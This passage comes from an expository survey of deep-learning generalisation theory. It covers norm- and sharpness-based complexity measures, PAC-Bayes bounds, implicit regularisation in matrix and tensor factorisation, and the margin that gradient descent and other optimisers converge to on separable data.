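| Spectral norm | Product of the layers' squared spectral norms | The width of every layer | 128 |

The product of the spectral norms also limits how fast the output can change with the input. This limit alone is not enough to explain generalisation. If its ratio to the margin is r and the input has n entries, the corresponding capacity bound is of order r^n, which is about 10^30 examples for r = 2 and n = 100.

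### Sharpness

Another candidate was sharpness, which is how much a small change in the weights raises the loss. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, found that SGD with large batches tends to end at sharp minima. The resulting networks generalised worse than those trained with small batches, which ended at flatter minima. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalise better, because their weights can be written with fewer digits, which shortens the description of the network.

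Keskar's measure allows each weight w_i to change by at most α(|w_i| + 1) and takes the largest resulting increase in the training loss:

sharpness = max L(w + ν) − L(w), over all changes with |ν_i| ≤ α(|w_i| + 1)

(The original definition also divides by 1 + L(w), which is close to 1 after training.)

The difficulty is again rescaling. In a network with one hidden unit, output u·v, input 1, label 1 and loss ½(uv − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and zero loss. Increasing v by 0.1 raises the output from 1 to 1.1 in the first case, a loss of 0.005, and from 1 to 2 in the second, a loss of 0.5. Keskar's measure partly compensates by allowing smaller changes to small weights, but with α = 0.0005 the second setting is still about nine times as sharp as the first, and (100, 0.01) is about 650 times as sharp.

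Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that, for almost any minimum of a ReLU network, rescaling the weights gives another minimum that computes the same function but has arbitrarily high curvature. In a two-layer network, multiplying the first layer by c and dividing the second by c makes the second derivatives of the loss c² times smaller for first-layer weights and c² times larger for second-layer weights. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding region with nearly the same loss does not help, because rescaling stretches that region without limit and makes every minimum infinitely flat.

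This proves that sharp minima that generalise exist, but not that training finds them. Dinh and colleagues note that, among the minima standard algorithms reach, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. The practical difficulty is to define flatness in a way that rescaling does not affect. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), this was still unsolved, since rescaling individual units could change the available measures.

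Curvature also fails to separate solutions in a simple linear model. The loss ½(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)² has the same second derivatives everywhere, so its curvature is the same at (1, 2) and (0, 2.5), although these two solutions make different predictions. Zhang and colleagues point out that this holds for linear models in general.

### Combining sharpness with a norm

Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that sharpness is only half of a complexity measure. PAC-Bayes theory supplies the other half. One chooses a probability distribution P over weights before seeing the data, trains the network to get weights w, and then adds random noise ν to them. With probability at least 1 − δ over the m training examples,

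expected error of the noisy network ≤ training error + expected sharpness + 4·√( (KL + ln(2m/δ)) / m )

The expected sharpness is the average increase in training error that the noise causes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from P. If P is a Gaussian centred at zero, and both P and the noise have standard deviation σ for every weight, then

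KL = ‖w‖² / 2σ²

Suppose m = 50,000, δ = 0.01 and the weights have l_2 norm 20. With σ = 0.1 the last term of the bound is 2.53, which makes the bound useless. With σ = 1 it is 0.26. More noise shrinks the last term but raises the expected sharpness. A flat minimum helps because the expected sharpness stays low even when the noise is large relative to the weights.

Combining sharpness with the norm handles changes of overall scale better than sharpness alone does. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without offsets by 10 does not change its classifications, but noise of the same size is then ten times smaller relative to the weights, so the network looks flatter. In the PAC-Bayes bound the norm also grows, which cancels this apparent gain. Multiplying σ by 10 as well leaves both KL and the noisy network's classifications unchanged. Rescaling a single unit can still loosen the bound,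 but the bound remains true.

Dziugaite and Roy showed that a bound of this kind can give useful numbers. They trained networks with SGD on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. For each network they then searched for the distribution of noisy weights that made the bound smallest, with a separate noise level for every weight. They centred P on the random initial weights instead of on zero. For six networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, the bound on the error was between 16% and 22%, while the noisy networks' test error was about 3%. When a network with 600 hidden units learned random labels, KL rose from 5,144 to 201,131 and the bound exceeded 1, as it should. The bound therefore meets the first requirement, although the task is easy and the guarantee covers only the noisy networks, not the original ones.

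Neyshabur and colleagues plotted expected sharpness against KL for a range of noise levels, so a lower curve means lower complexity. They did not minimise the bound itself because they considered the way it adds these two terms too loose. The noise on each weight had standard deviation α(10|w_i| + 1). The simple formula for KL then requires P to have the same noise levels, which depend on the trained weights, although P should be fixed in advance. The curves are therefore best read as comparisons between networks rather than as guarantees.

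### True labels, random labels and bad minima

The first test used a version of VGG with eight convolutional layers. Neyshabur and colleagues trained it on subsets of CIFAR-10 of increasing size, with true or random labels, until the cross-entropy loss fell below 0.0001. They used no weight decay, but the network included dropout and batch normalisation, so the test compares complexity measures on trained networks without isolating the effect of the optimiser.

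They expected complexity to grow roughly in proportion to the number of random labels, because the network has to memorise each one separately. With true labels, it should grow slowly once the network has learned the underlying pattern. All four norms, divided by the margin, were higher for random labels, and the gap widened as the training set grew. The difference was clearest in the l_2 norm and the l_2 path norm.

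Sharpness did worse. In the larger runs, networks trained on random labels were sharper than those trained on true labels, as expected, but in the smaller runs they were less sharp. Combining sharpness with KL ranked the networks correctly. For example, at an expected sharpness of 0.05, random labels required a larger norm than true labels.

The second test compared different minima of the same training loss. Neyshabur and colleagues chose 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with true labels as the training set and added a "confusion set" of other CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The network fitted both sets perfectly, so each result was a global minimum of the loss on the 10,000 true examples. Test error rose with the size of the confusion set, and the norms rose with it. Sharpness alone again predicted test error poorly, but among networks with the same expected sharpness, those with higher test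 error had larger norms.

This experiment tests the third phenomenon only indirectly, because its networks differ as a result of additional data, whereas the phenomenon concerns networks trained on the same data with different optimisers. As in the first test, the networks with high complexity had to memorise random labels. A measure could detect this memorisation yet fail to distinguish between networks fitted to clean data by different optimisers. The experiment shows that SGD can reach bad global minima when the objective includes wrong labels, but not how common such minima are.

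### Where every measure failed

For the third test, Neyshabur and colleagues repeated the 2014 experiment on width. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, without dropout or batch normalisation. Again, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, and test error kept falling as the networks got wider.

Up to 128 hidden units, all the norms fell along with the test error. Beyond that point they no longer accounted for the improvement:

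- The l_2 norm and the l_1 path norm rose with width.
- The l_2 path norm behaved better, but its capacity bound includes the width as a factor. Each doubling of the hidden layer would have to halve the sum of squared path values just to keep the bound level, and the decrease was too small.
- The bound based on the spectral norm has the same problem, and the spectral norm itself rose somewhat beyond 512 units.
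- The combination of sharpness and KL improved up to 128 units but did not explain the results for wider networks.

The observation that had started the programme in 2014 remained unexplained. The norms tested distinguished networks that had memorised noise from networks that had not, but did not explain why a network with 1,000 hidden units generalises better than one with 128.

One possible reason is that these norms include the random initial weights. Dziugaite and Roy's bound instead measures how far the weights are from their initial values, but it still rose slightly with width. Doubling a hidden layer from 600 to 1,200 units raised the bound from 16.1% to 17.9%, while the SGD network's test error stayed at 1.8%.

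No measure that Neyshabur and colleagues tried showed that the optimiser found simpler solutions in the widest networks. They nevertheless wrote that implicit regularisation by the optimiser was "the only possible explanation" for the effect of width, because the objective contained no penalty. The test does not support so strong a claim, since the architecture or the random initial weights could be responsible instead, as in 2014.

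### What keeps sharpness low

In a linear model, the effect of noise on the output depends only on the noise and the input, but in a deep network it also depends on how the layers interact. Two deep networks with the same norm can therefore differ greatly in sharpness. Neyshabur and colleagues gave three conditions that together keep expected sharpness low.

The first condition is that successive layers do not cancel each other. Suppose one layer sends all its signal along the direction (1, 0), and the next responds only to signals along (0, 1). Both layers have sizeable weights, but the output is zero. A little noise in either layer lets some signal through, which is a huge change relative to that output. The condition therefore requires the combined effect of any run of consecutive layers to be reasonably large compared with the sizes of the individual layers.

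The second condition requires that few hidden units have a weighted sum very close to zero, where the slightest noise can switch them on or off. The share of units within a small distance of zero must be at most proportional to that distance.

The third condition excludes units whose incoming weights are far larger than is typical for their layer, because such a unit could produce a very large signal when noise in earlier layers switches it on. If all three conditions hold, noise of a suitable size in each layer gives a generalisation bound that grows only linearly with depth, whereas the norm bounds tested in the same paper grow exponentially.

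The conditions held in a trained MNIST network with ten layers, 1,000 units per hidden layer and more than 10 million weights. For example, no unit's incoming norm was more than about three times the average for its layer. Neyshabur's thesis presents this result under the heading of implicit regularisation by SGD. But the same network satisfied the conditions almost equally well before training, when its weights were random, so the initialisation is a more natural explanation than SGD, although training did not destroy the property. The experiment also included no network trained on random labels, so it does not show whether the conditions distinguish networks that generalise from those that do not.

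## Matrix factorisation from 2017: does gradient descent minimise a norm?

Measurements of trained networks in 2017 did not show which quantity, if any, gradient descent keeps small. Researchers could study this question precisely in matrix factorisation, a simpler setting. In the 2014 paper's analogy, weight decay on a two-layer linear network acted as a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). It was unclear whether gradient descent also minimises this norm without a penalty.

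### Completing a matrix with a two-layer network

Matrix completion is the task of predicting the missing entries of a matrix from the observed ones. The rows might be users, the columns films and the entries ratings. The observed entries are the training set, and the error on the remaining entries is the test error. The task is impossible unless the matrix has some structure, and the usual assumption is low rank. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 has 10,000 entries but only 975 degrees of freedom.

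The factorisation W = W2·W1 describes a linear network with first-layer weights W1 and second-layer weights W2, which turns an input x into Wx. If x has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, the output is column j of W. An observed entry in row i and column j is therefore a training label for output i for that input. With 100 hidden units, the product can be any 100 × 100 matrix, so the architecture does not limit the rank.

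Running gradient descent directly on the entries of W gives a different result, although the hypothesis class and the loss are the same. An unobserved entry does not affect the loss, so its gradient is always zero, and gradient descent from zero leaves it at zero. In the factorised form, entries in the same row or column share weights, so fitting the observed entries also changes the unobserved ones.

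### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, including Neyshabur and Srebro, studied this difference in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017). They worked mainly with symmetric matrices of the form X = UUᵀ, which have no negative eigenvalues. They allowed general linear measurements ⟨A_i, X⟩, each a weighted sum of the entries of X. In matrix completion, each A_i picks out one entry.

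One experiment used 300 random measurements of a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 to train a factor matrix U with 2,500 weights. With small steps from a start near zero, gradient descent reconstructed the matrix well, and its solution had almost the smallest nuclear norm of any matrix that fits the measurements. With only 25 measurements, too few to recover the matrix, it still found a fit with a low nuclear norm. An exhaustive search of small problems covered every valid pattern of four observations in a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix, with ten possible values for each observation. From tiny initial weights, most solutions had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm, and numerical error could explain the deviations.

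They conjectured that this holds in general. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starts from α times a fixed matrix of full rank and runs to convergence. If the end points approach a limit as α shrinks towards zero, and that limit fits the data, then according to the conjecture it has the smallest nuclear norm of all the matrices that fit the data and have no negative eigenvalues.

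A test on real data, about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, gave a more mixed result.

| Solution | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Factorising the matrix made a large difference. But gradient descent on the factors had a lower test error than the minimum-norm solution despite its higher nuclear norm, so a small nuclear norm cannot fully explain its success. Some of the simulations also showed a gap between the norm gradient descent reached and the minimum norm. Gunasekar and colleagues thought that non-zero starting weights or numerical error might have caused this gap, but acknowledged that the conjecture might need weakening.

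### The case with a proof

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for starting points proportional to the identity matrix and measurement matrices that commute, meaning A_i·A_j = A_j·A_i for every pair. If these measurement matrices are all diagonal, the problem becomes linear regression with every weight written as a square.

For example, let w1 = u1² and w2 = u2², and fit w1 + 2·w2 = 5 by gradient flow on u1 and u2. The slopes of the loss are proportional to u1 and 2·u2, so the logarithm of w2 grows twice as fast as the logarithm of w1. If both weights start at α and w1 grows by a factor of k, then w2 grows by k². Training stops when

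αk + 2αk² = 5

For α = 0.01 the solution is (0.156, 2.42), and for α = 0.0001 it is (0.016, 2.49). As α shrinks, the solution approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest l_1 norm. Gradient descent applied directly to w1 and w2, starting from zero, reaches (1, 2), which has the smallest l_2 norm. Squaring the parameters therefore changes the norm that gradient descent minimises from l_2 to, approximately and for small α, l_1. For a diagonal matrix with no negative entries, the l_1 norm is the nuclear norm.

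Commuting symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors, so the same argument applies to the eigenvalues of X. If the matrices do not commute, the order of the updates matters, and their combined effect has no simple formula. Measurements of two off-diagonal entries in the same row do not commute, so the theorem does not cover most matrix completion problems.

Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved a result for measurements that need not commute. They required the restricted isometry property, which says that for every matrix X of sufficiently low rank

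(1 − δ)·‖X‖² ≤ (1/m) Σ_i ⟨A_i, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖X‖²

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries and δ is small. The measurements then nearly preserve the size of any low-rank matrix. Random Gaussian measurements have this property if their number is of order dr² for a d × d matrix of rank r, apart from logarithmic factors. From a small start, gradient descent with an ordinary finite step size then recovers the true matrix. The error depends on the size of the initial weights and not on how many weights there are in excess of what the task needs. It also stays small for a long time, so there is no need to stop training at a precise moment.

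The proof compares training with an ideal case in which the loss covers the whole matrix. There, gradient descent from a small start passes only through matrices of at most the true rank. On such matrices the actual loss behaves much like the ideal one, so actual training also stays close to low-rank matrices.

Matrix completion does not have the restricted isometry property, because a matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved has rank 1 but all its measurements are zero. When the property does hold, the fit of lowest rank is also the fit of smallest nuclear norm, so the theorem cannot show whether gradient descent minimises rank or nuclear norm.

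### Deeper factorisations

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested whether gradient descent favours low rank or small nuclear norm, using problems with too few observations for minimising the nuclear norm to recover the true matrix. They also added depth by writing W as a product of N matrices, which is a linear network with N layers.

They completed 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. With many observed entries, networks of every depth found the true matrix, which also had the smallest nuclear norm. With fewer entries, depths 3 and 4 were much more accurate than depth 2. The solutions at every depth had a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the matrix of smallest nuclear norm that fits the observed entries. The effective rank is a smooth version of the rank, computed from the entropy of the singular values after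 dividing them by their sum. It is 2 if two singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 if one is much larger than the rest.

Arora and colleagues showed that the existing proof for commuting measurements works at any depth and always leads to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. It therefore could not explain why depth mattered in these results. They then analysed how the singular values change during training.

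The simplest case has numbers in place of matrices. Let σ be the product of N equal factors, each σ^(1/N), and let g be the rate at which σ would grow under direct gradient flow. Each factor grows at the rate g times the product of the other factors. By the product rule, σ then grows at the rate

N · g · σ^(2 − 2/N)

Arora and colleagues proved that the growth rate of each singular value in a deep factorisation depends on its size and on how strongly the gradient pulls in its direction. When the pull is equal, larger singular values grow faster. A singular value of 1 grows 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 at depth 2, 464 times as fast at depth 3 and 1,000 times as fast at depth 4. Without factorisation, the two would grow at the same rate. Deep factorisation therefore produces a few large singular values and many tiny ones.

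The formula assumes gradient flow and layers that are balanced at the start, meaning that W_(j+1)ᵀ·W_(j+1) = W_j·W_jᵀ for each pair of neighbouring layers. Small random weights satisfy this approximately.

Arora and colleagues conjectured that for every norm there are observations for which gradient descent, started near zero and run with small steps, does not minimise that norm. This contradicts the 2017 conjecture.

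### A problem in which every norm grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved the second conjecture with a 2 × 2 matrix. Its rows are (x, 1) and (1, 0), and the entry x is missing.

The product of the two singular values is the absolute value of the determinant, which is |x·0 − 1·1| = 1 for every x. Their squares add up to x² + 2, so the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, is √(x² + 4).

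| Missing entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The nuclear norm, the spectral norm and the l_2 norm of the entries are all smallest at x = 0. No choice of x gives rank 1 exactly, but the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as |x| grows, so minimising any of these norms conflicts with approaching rank 1.

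The sign of the determinant decides what gradient flow does:

1. In a factorisation of depth two or more, a singular value changes ever more slowly as it shrinks, and never reaches zero in finite time. The determinant therefore never reaches zero either, so it keeps its initial sign.
2. Every exact fit has determinant −1. If the determinant starts out positive, gradient flow cannot reach an exact fit with a finite x.
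3. The loss can still approach zero. The off-diagonal entries then approach 1 and the lower right entry, w22, approaches 0. Because the determinant stays positive, x·w22 must exceed the product of the off-diagonal entries.
4. If the off-diagonal entries are 1 and w22 is 0.01, for instance, x must be greater than 100. As w22 goes to 0, x grows without limit in absolute value.

Any norm of the matrix is at least a constant times |x|, minus another constant, so every norm diverges with |x|, while the effective rank falls towards 1. For the usual random initialisations, the determinant is positive with probability one half, because flipping the signs in one row of a layer reverses the determinant's sign but leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged. Making the initial weights smaller does not change this probability.

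The theorem assumes gradient flow, balanced layers and a loss that goes to zero. An extension covers approximately balanced layers. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss goes to zero at depth two when the initial product is a small multiple of the identity matrix. In their experiments using gradient descent with small steps and random initial weights, the missing entry also grew as the loss fell, most clearly at depth three and above.

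The result does not depend on the observed zero being exact. If the lower right entry is 0.01, the smallest nuclear norm is 2, at x = 0.01. If the determinant must be positive, any exact fit has x of at least 100 and a nuclear norm of at least 100.01, which is finite but at least about 50 times the minimum.

Razin and Cohen acknowledged that they had not formally refuted the 2017 conjecture, which applies only when the solutions approach a finite limit. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, gave a counterexample that meets this condition. The observed entries of a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix are 1 in row 1, column 3, and 100 in row 1, column 4 and in row 2, column 3, together with their mirror images. The smallest nuclear norm of any completion is 400, attained by a rank-2 matrix. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small start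 instead converges to the rank-1 matrix vvᵀ with v = (1, 100, 1, 100), whose nuclear norm is 20,002.

### Greedy low-rank learning

Li, Luo and Lyu also described how gradient flow, instead of minimising a norm, increases the rank of W = UUᵀ step by step. When U is close to zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to W hardly changes, and each part of U grows exponentially at a rate set by an eigenvalue of the negative gradient. The part with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates, so W is nearly of rank 1. W then approaches a local minimum of the loss among rank-1 matrices. If the loss is still too high, a second direction starts to grow and W approaches rank 2. This repeats until W fits the data.

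They called the corresponding algorithm greedy low-rank learning. It starts with rank 1, trains until progress stops, adds one small column to U in the most promising direction, and continues. Under certain assumptions, including that a single direction grows fastest at each stage, the path of gradient flow approaches that of this algorithm as the initial weights shrink.

The stages are easiest to see when every entry of the matrix is observed. If the target has eigenvalues μ_i and W starts at α times the identity matrix, its i-th eigenvalue rises from near 0 to near μ_i at about time ln(1/α)/(2μ_i). For target eigenvalues of 3 and 1 and α = 10⁻⁶, these times are 2.3 and 6.9. At time 4 the first eigenvalue is close to 3, while the second is still about 0.003. With α = 0.1 the times are 0.4 and 1.2, so the stages overlap. Li, Luo and Lyu found that greater depth makes the process much less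 sensitive to the size of the initial weights, so it is more likely to occur at the sizes practitioners use.

More recent theory concerns the timing of the stages. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) traces the stages to the different speeds at which the components grow and examines how small the initial weights must be. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that the low-rank effect is visible for a period during training if the steps and initial weights are small enough.

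A greedy search need not find the lowest rank. In *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) showed that the result depends on which entries are observed. Each observed entry can be treated as a link between its row and its column. When the links joined all the observed rows and columns into one network, gradient descent from small weights found the lowest rank in their experiments, although they did not prove that it always does. When the links formed separate groups, gradient descent generally did not find the lowest rank.

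For example, suppose a 3 × 3 matrix has corner entries 1, 3, 3 and 9 and centre entry 5, and the other four entries are missing. The vector (1, √5, 3) multiplied by its transpose gives a rank-1 completion. But the corners share no row or column with the centre, so gradient descent fits them independently. It fits the corners first, then the centre, and ends at rank 2.

The 2017 conjecture is correct in this example. No completion has a nuclear norm below 1 + 5 + 9 = 15, and gradient descent from a vanishingly small initialisation reaches this minimum. Bai and colleagues proved that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm whenever the observed entries form separate, complete blocks. For other disconnected patterns, it generally minimised neither the norm nor the rank. Low rank is therefore a better general description of the solutions it finds than a small norm, although it does not hold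 exactly in every case.

### From linear to non-linear networks

A linear network can represent only linear functions, so these results matter for deep learning only if something similar happens with non-linear units. The easiest extension is to a network whose hidden units square their weighted sums and whose output adds the squares. This network computes xᵀUUᵀx, so training it also means learning the matrix UUᵀ. Li, Ma and Zhang extended their recovery theorem to this case with a slightly modified algorithm.

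*Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2021) replaced matrices with tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices. A rank-1 tensor with three indices has entries of the form a_i·b_j·c_k, and the rank of a tensor is the smallest number of such terms that sum to it. In the corresponding network, each hidden unit selects one weight for every input variable and multiplies these weights. The output is the sum of the hidden units, so each active unit adds at most 1 to the rank.

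With balanced weights, each unit's contribution grows at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/N, where N is the number of input variables. This matches the formula for deep linear networks. In one experiment, a network with 1,000 hidden units was trained by gradient descent on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries of a rank-5 tensor of size 10 × 10 × 10 × 10. When the initial weights were small enough, only five units grew substantially, and the reconstruction was accurate. The paper's theorem is narrower. It shows that training follows a rank-1 path for any chosen length of time if the initial weights are small enough, but it requires a particular loss and a unit that starts with an advantage over the others.

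Razin and colleagues also tested whether tensors of low rank can fit real data. They reduced MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, to black and white and trained predictors to separate one class from the rest. A rank-1 tensor, with about 1,568 parameters, fitted the 60,000 training images accurately, but not when the labels were random or noise replaced the images. This makes tensor rank a plausible complexity measure, but they fixed the rank in advance, so the test does not show that gradient descent would find a low-rank solution by itself.

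Razin's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), extended the theory to deep convolutional networks, again with units that multiply their inputs. ReLU networks do not have this structure, and each type of network needs its own definition of rank. The literature summary in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) lists studies that found low rank in weight matrices, in features and in the derivatives of the output. It also notes that theorems against norms as an explanation do not rule out rank. For ReLU networks, theorists still rely on special data. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026), for instance, studies learning in stages when the inputs are perpendicular to one another. Bai and colleagues saw rank rise step by step in the part of a transformer's attention mechanism that multiplies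 two weight matrices, but called these experiments preliminary.

Low rank can also conflict with maximising the margin, the other quantity in the norm-based bounds. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) reports that training a simplified model of a deep classifier often converged to a low-rank solution even though another solution had a larger margin relative to the size of its weights. After long training, the effective rank was lower in deeper networks and higher when the initial weights were larger.

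## Which margin each optimiser maximises: results from 2017 to 2026

Matrix completion uses the squared loss, so training can reach an end point. The cross-entropy loss usually used for classifiers never reaches zero, so training has no end point, but the direction of the weights can still converge. For linear classifiers, theorists know exactly which direction several common optimisers converge to.

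### Gradient descent on separable data

Suppose a linear classifier has labels +1 and −1 and the training data are separable, meaning that some weight vector u gives every example a positive margin. With two labels, the cross-entropy loss is also called the logistic loss. For a large margin z, it nearly equals the exponential loss e^(−z), which gives shorter proofs.

At any finite weights, a small step along u raises every margin and lowers the loss, so the gradient is never zero. But gradient descent with small enough steps makes the gradient approach zero, which requires every margin, and therefore the norm of the weights, to grow without limit. Classification depends only on the sign of the output, so only the direction w/‖w‖ affects it.

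Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the l_2 maximum-margin direction. Let ŵ be the shortest weight vector, in l_2 norm, that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A support vector machine, an older method that maximises the margin explicitly, would return the same vector. After t steps of gradient descent,

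w(t) = ŵ · ln t + remainder

For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded, and for the exceptions it grows no faster than ln ln t. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size. A similar theorem covers the cross-entropy loss with several classes. The loss must have an exponential tail, because losses that fall more slowly, for example as a negative power of the margin, can lead to other directions.

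The idea of the proof is that a few examples come to dominate the gradient.

1. With the exponential loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−margin).
2. Suppose the weights are g times a fixed vector, and that this vector gives one example a margin of 1 and another a margin of 1.5. The contributions are e^(−g) and e^(−1.5g). At g = 20, the second is about 22,000 times smaller.
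3. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest margin affect the gradient. The weights then point along a combination of these examples with non-negative coefficients.
4. The shortest vector with all margins at least 1 has exactly this form, so the limit must be the maximum-margin direction.

The data point (1, 2) with label +1 shows how slowly this happens. The weights can be written as s·(1, 2) + r·(2, −1). Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so r never changes. If training starts from (3, −1), then r = 1.4. With the squared loss and label 5, the r component remained in the final solution, (3.8, 0.6). With the exponential loss, it becomes negligible next to s, but under gradient flow s grows only roughly as ln(5t)/5. It reaches ten times r, which is 14, at a training time of about 5 × 10^29, when the loss is about 4 × 10^(−31).

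In general, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks as 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Soudry and colleagues suggested that this is why training beyond zero training error can still help. They illustrated it with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Passes through the data | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 norm of the last layer | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
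| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. The theory explains this well, since the margin of a misclassified image becomes more negative as the weights grow, which raises its loss. Validation loss is therefore a poor guide to when to stop. The case for very long training is weaker, because the last 3,600 passes lowered the error by only 0.2 percentage points. Slow convergence need not hurt generalisation. Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that a linear classifier generalises long before it is close to the limit, because its margin is already large enough on enough of the data.

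### Steepest descent in other norms

In 2018, Gunasekar and colleagues extended the theorem from gradient descent to steepest descent in any norm. On separable data with the exponential loss, the smallest margin divided by ‖w‖ approaches its maximum, where ‖w‖ is measured in the same norm as the optimiser's steps.

1. Let γ be the largest possible ratio, and let u be a vector of norm 1 that attains it. Moving along u raises every margin at a rate of at least γ, so it lowers the loss at a rate of at least γ times the loss.
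2. Steepest descent lowers the loss at least as fast as moving along u. So ln(1/loss) rises by at least γ for each unit of distance travelled.
3. The loss is a sum that includes e^(−smallest margin), so the smallest margin is at least ln(1/loss).
4. ‖w‖ grows by at most 1 for each unit of distance. Over a long distance, the ratio of margin to norm therefore approaches γ, which it cannot exceed.

For the data point (1, 2) with label +1, the maximum-margin direction is the w of norm 1 that makes w1 + 2·w2 largest. Under the l_∞ norm, which is the largest absolute weight, both weights can be 1, so the maximum is at w = (1, 1). Steepest descent in this norm is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of each partial derivative.

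| Method | Norm | Direction | Margin at norm 1 | Label given to (4, −1) | Label given to (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | l_2 | (1, 2) | 2.24 | +1 | −1 |
| Sign descent | l_∞ | (1, 1) | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Coordinate descent | l_1 | (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The three classifiers agree on the training example but not on new inputs. Each margin is measured in a different norm, so the margin of 3 does not make sign descent the best method.

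Coordinate descent on the exponential loss is essentially AdaBoost, a method from the 1990s that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Researchers had already used the l_1 margin to explain why AdaBoost generalises well. The theorem requires a limit on the step size, because coordinate descent that fully minimises the loss along each coordinate can converge to a direction with an l_1 margin smaller than the maximum.

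Gunasekar and colleagues showed that the matching claim fails for the squared loss, where steepest descent does not always end at the solution closest to its starting point in the chosen norm. They ran steepest descent in the l_(4/3) norm on two examples, (1, 1, 1) with label 1 and (1, 2, 0) with label 10. The solution depended on the step size, and even with infinitely small steps it was not the closest one.

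In most norms a step is not proportional to the gradient, so the proof for gradient descent does not carry over. That proof relied on the total movement being a combination of the inputs. Other methods first transform each gradient, and the sum of the transformed gradients need not satisfy the corresponding condition. With a single example, every gradient lies along the same line, so the problem does not arise. With several examples and the squared loss, the weights move only a finite distance, so the early steps still affect where they end up. Under the exponential loss the distance is infinite, and the effect of the early steps becomes negligible.

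The direction AdaGrad converges to can depend on its starting values and step size, even though the weights grow without limit. AdaGrad divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that these sums stay bounded on separable data, so their early values affect all later steps. With the single data point (1, 2), AdaGrad moves along (1, 1) if the sums start at zero. If they start at a positive value, the limiting direction lies between (1, 1) and (1, 2), depending on that value and the step size.

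### How the architecture changes the margin

A linear network with one output computes ⟨β, x⟩ for some vector β, whatever its depth. Gradient descent updates the layers' weights, not β directly, so the architecture affects which β it reaches. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues compared fully connected networks with convolutional networks whose filters are as long as the input and wrap around at its end. Both architectures can represent every linear function.

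In both cases, gradient descent approaches the direction of a stationary point of the same problem, which is to minimise the sum of squared weights while keeping every margin at least 1. The architectures differ in how small that sum can be for a given β.

In a fully connected network of depth L, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces β is L·‖β‖_2^(2/L). This minimum increases with the l_2 norm of β, so networks of any depth have the same maximum-margin direction as a single layer.

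In a convolutional network, it helps to write β as a sum of waves of different frequencies, using the Fourier transform. Convolution multiplies the coefficients of each frequency, so the coefficient of β at one frequency is a product of L numbers, one per layer. If the product has absolute value b, the sum of the squares of the L numbers is at least L·b^(2/L), by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The total is therefore

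L · Σ over frequencies |β̂_j|^(2/L)

where β̂_j is the coefficient of β at frequency j. Minimising this amounts to an l_(2/L) penalty on the coefficients. At depth two it is the l_1 norm, which favours few frequencies, and the preference becomes stronger as depth increases.

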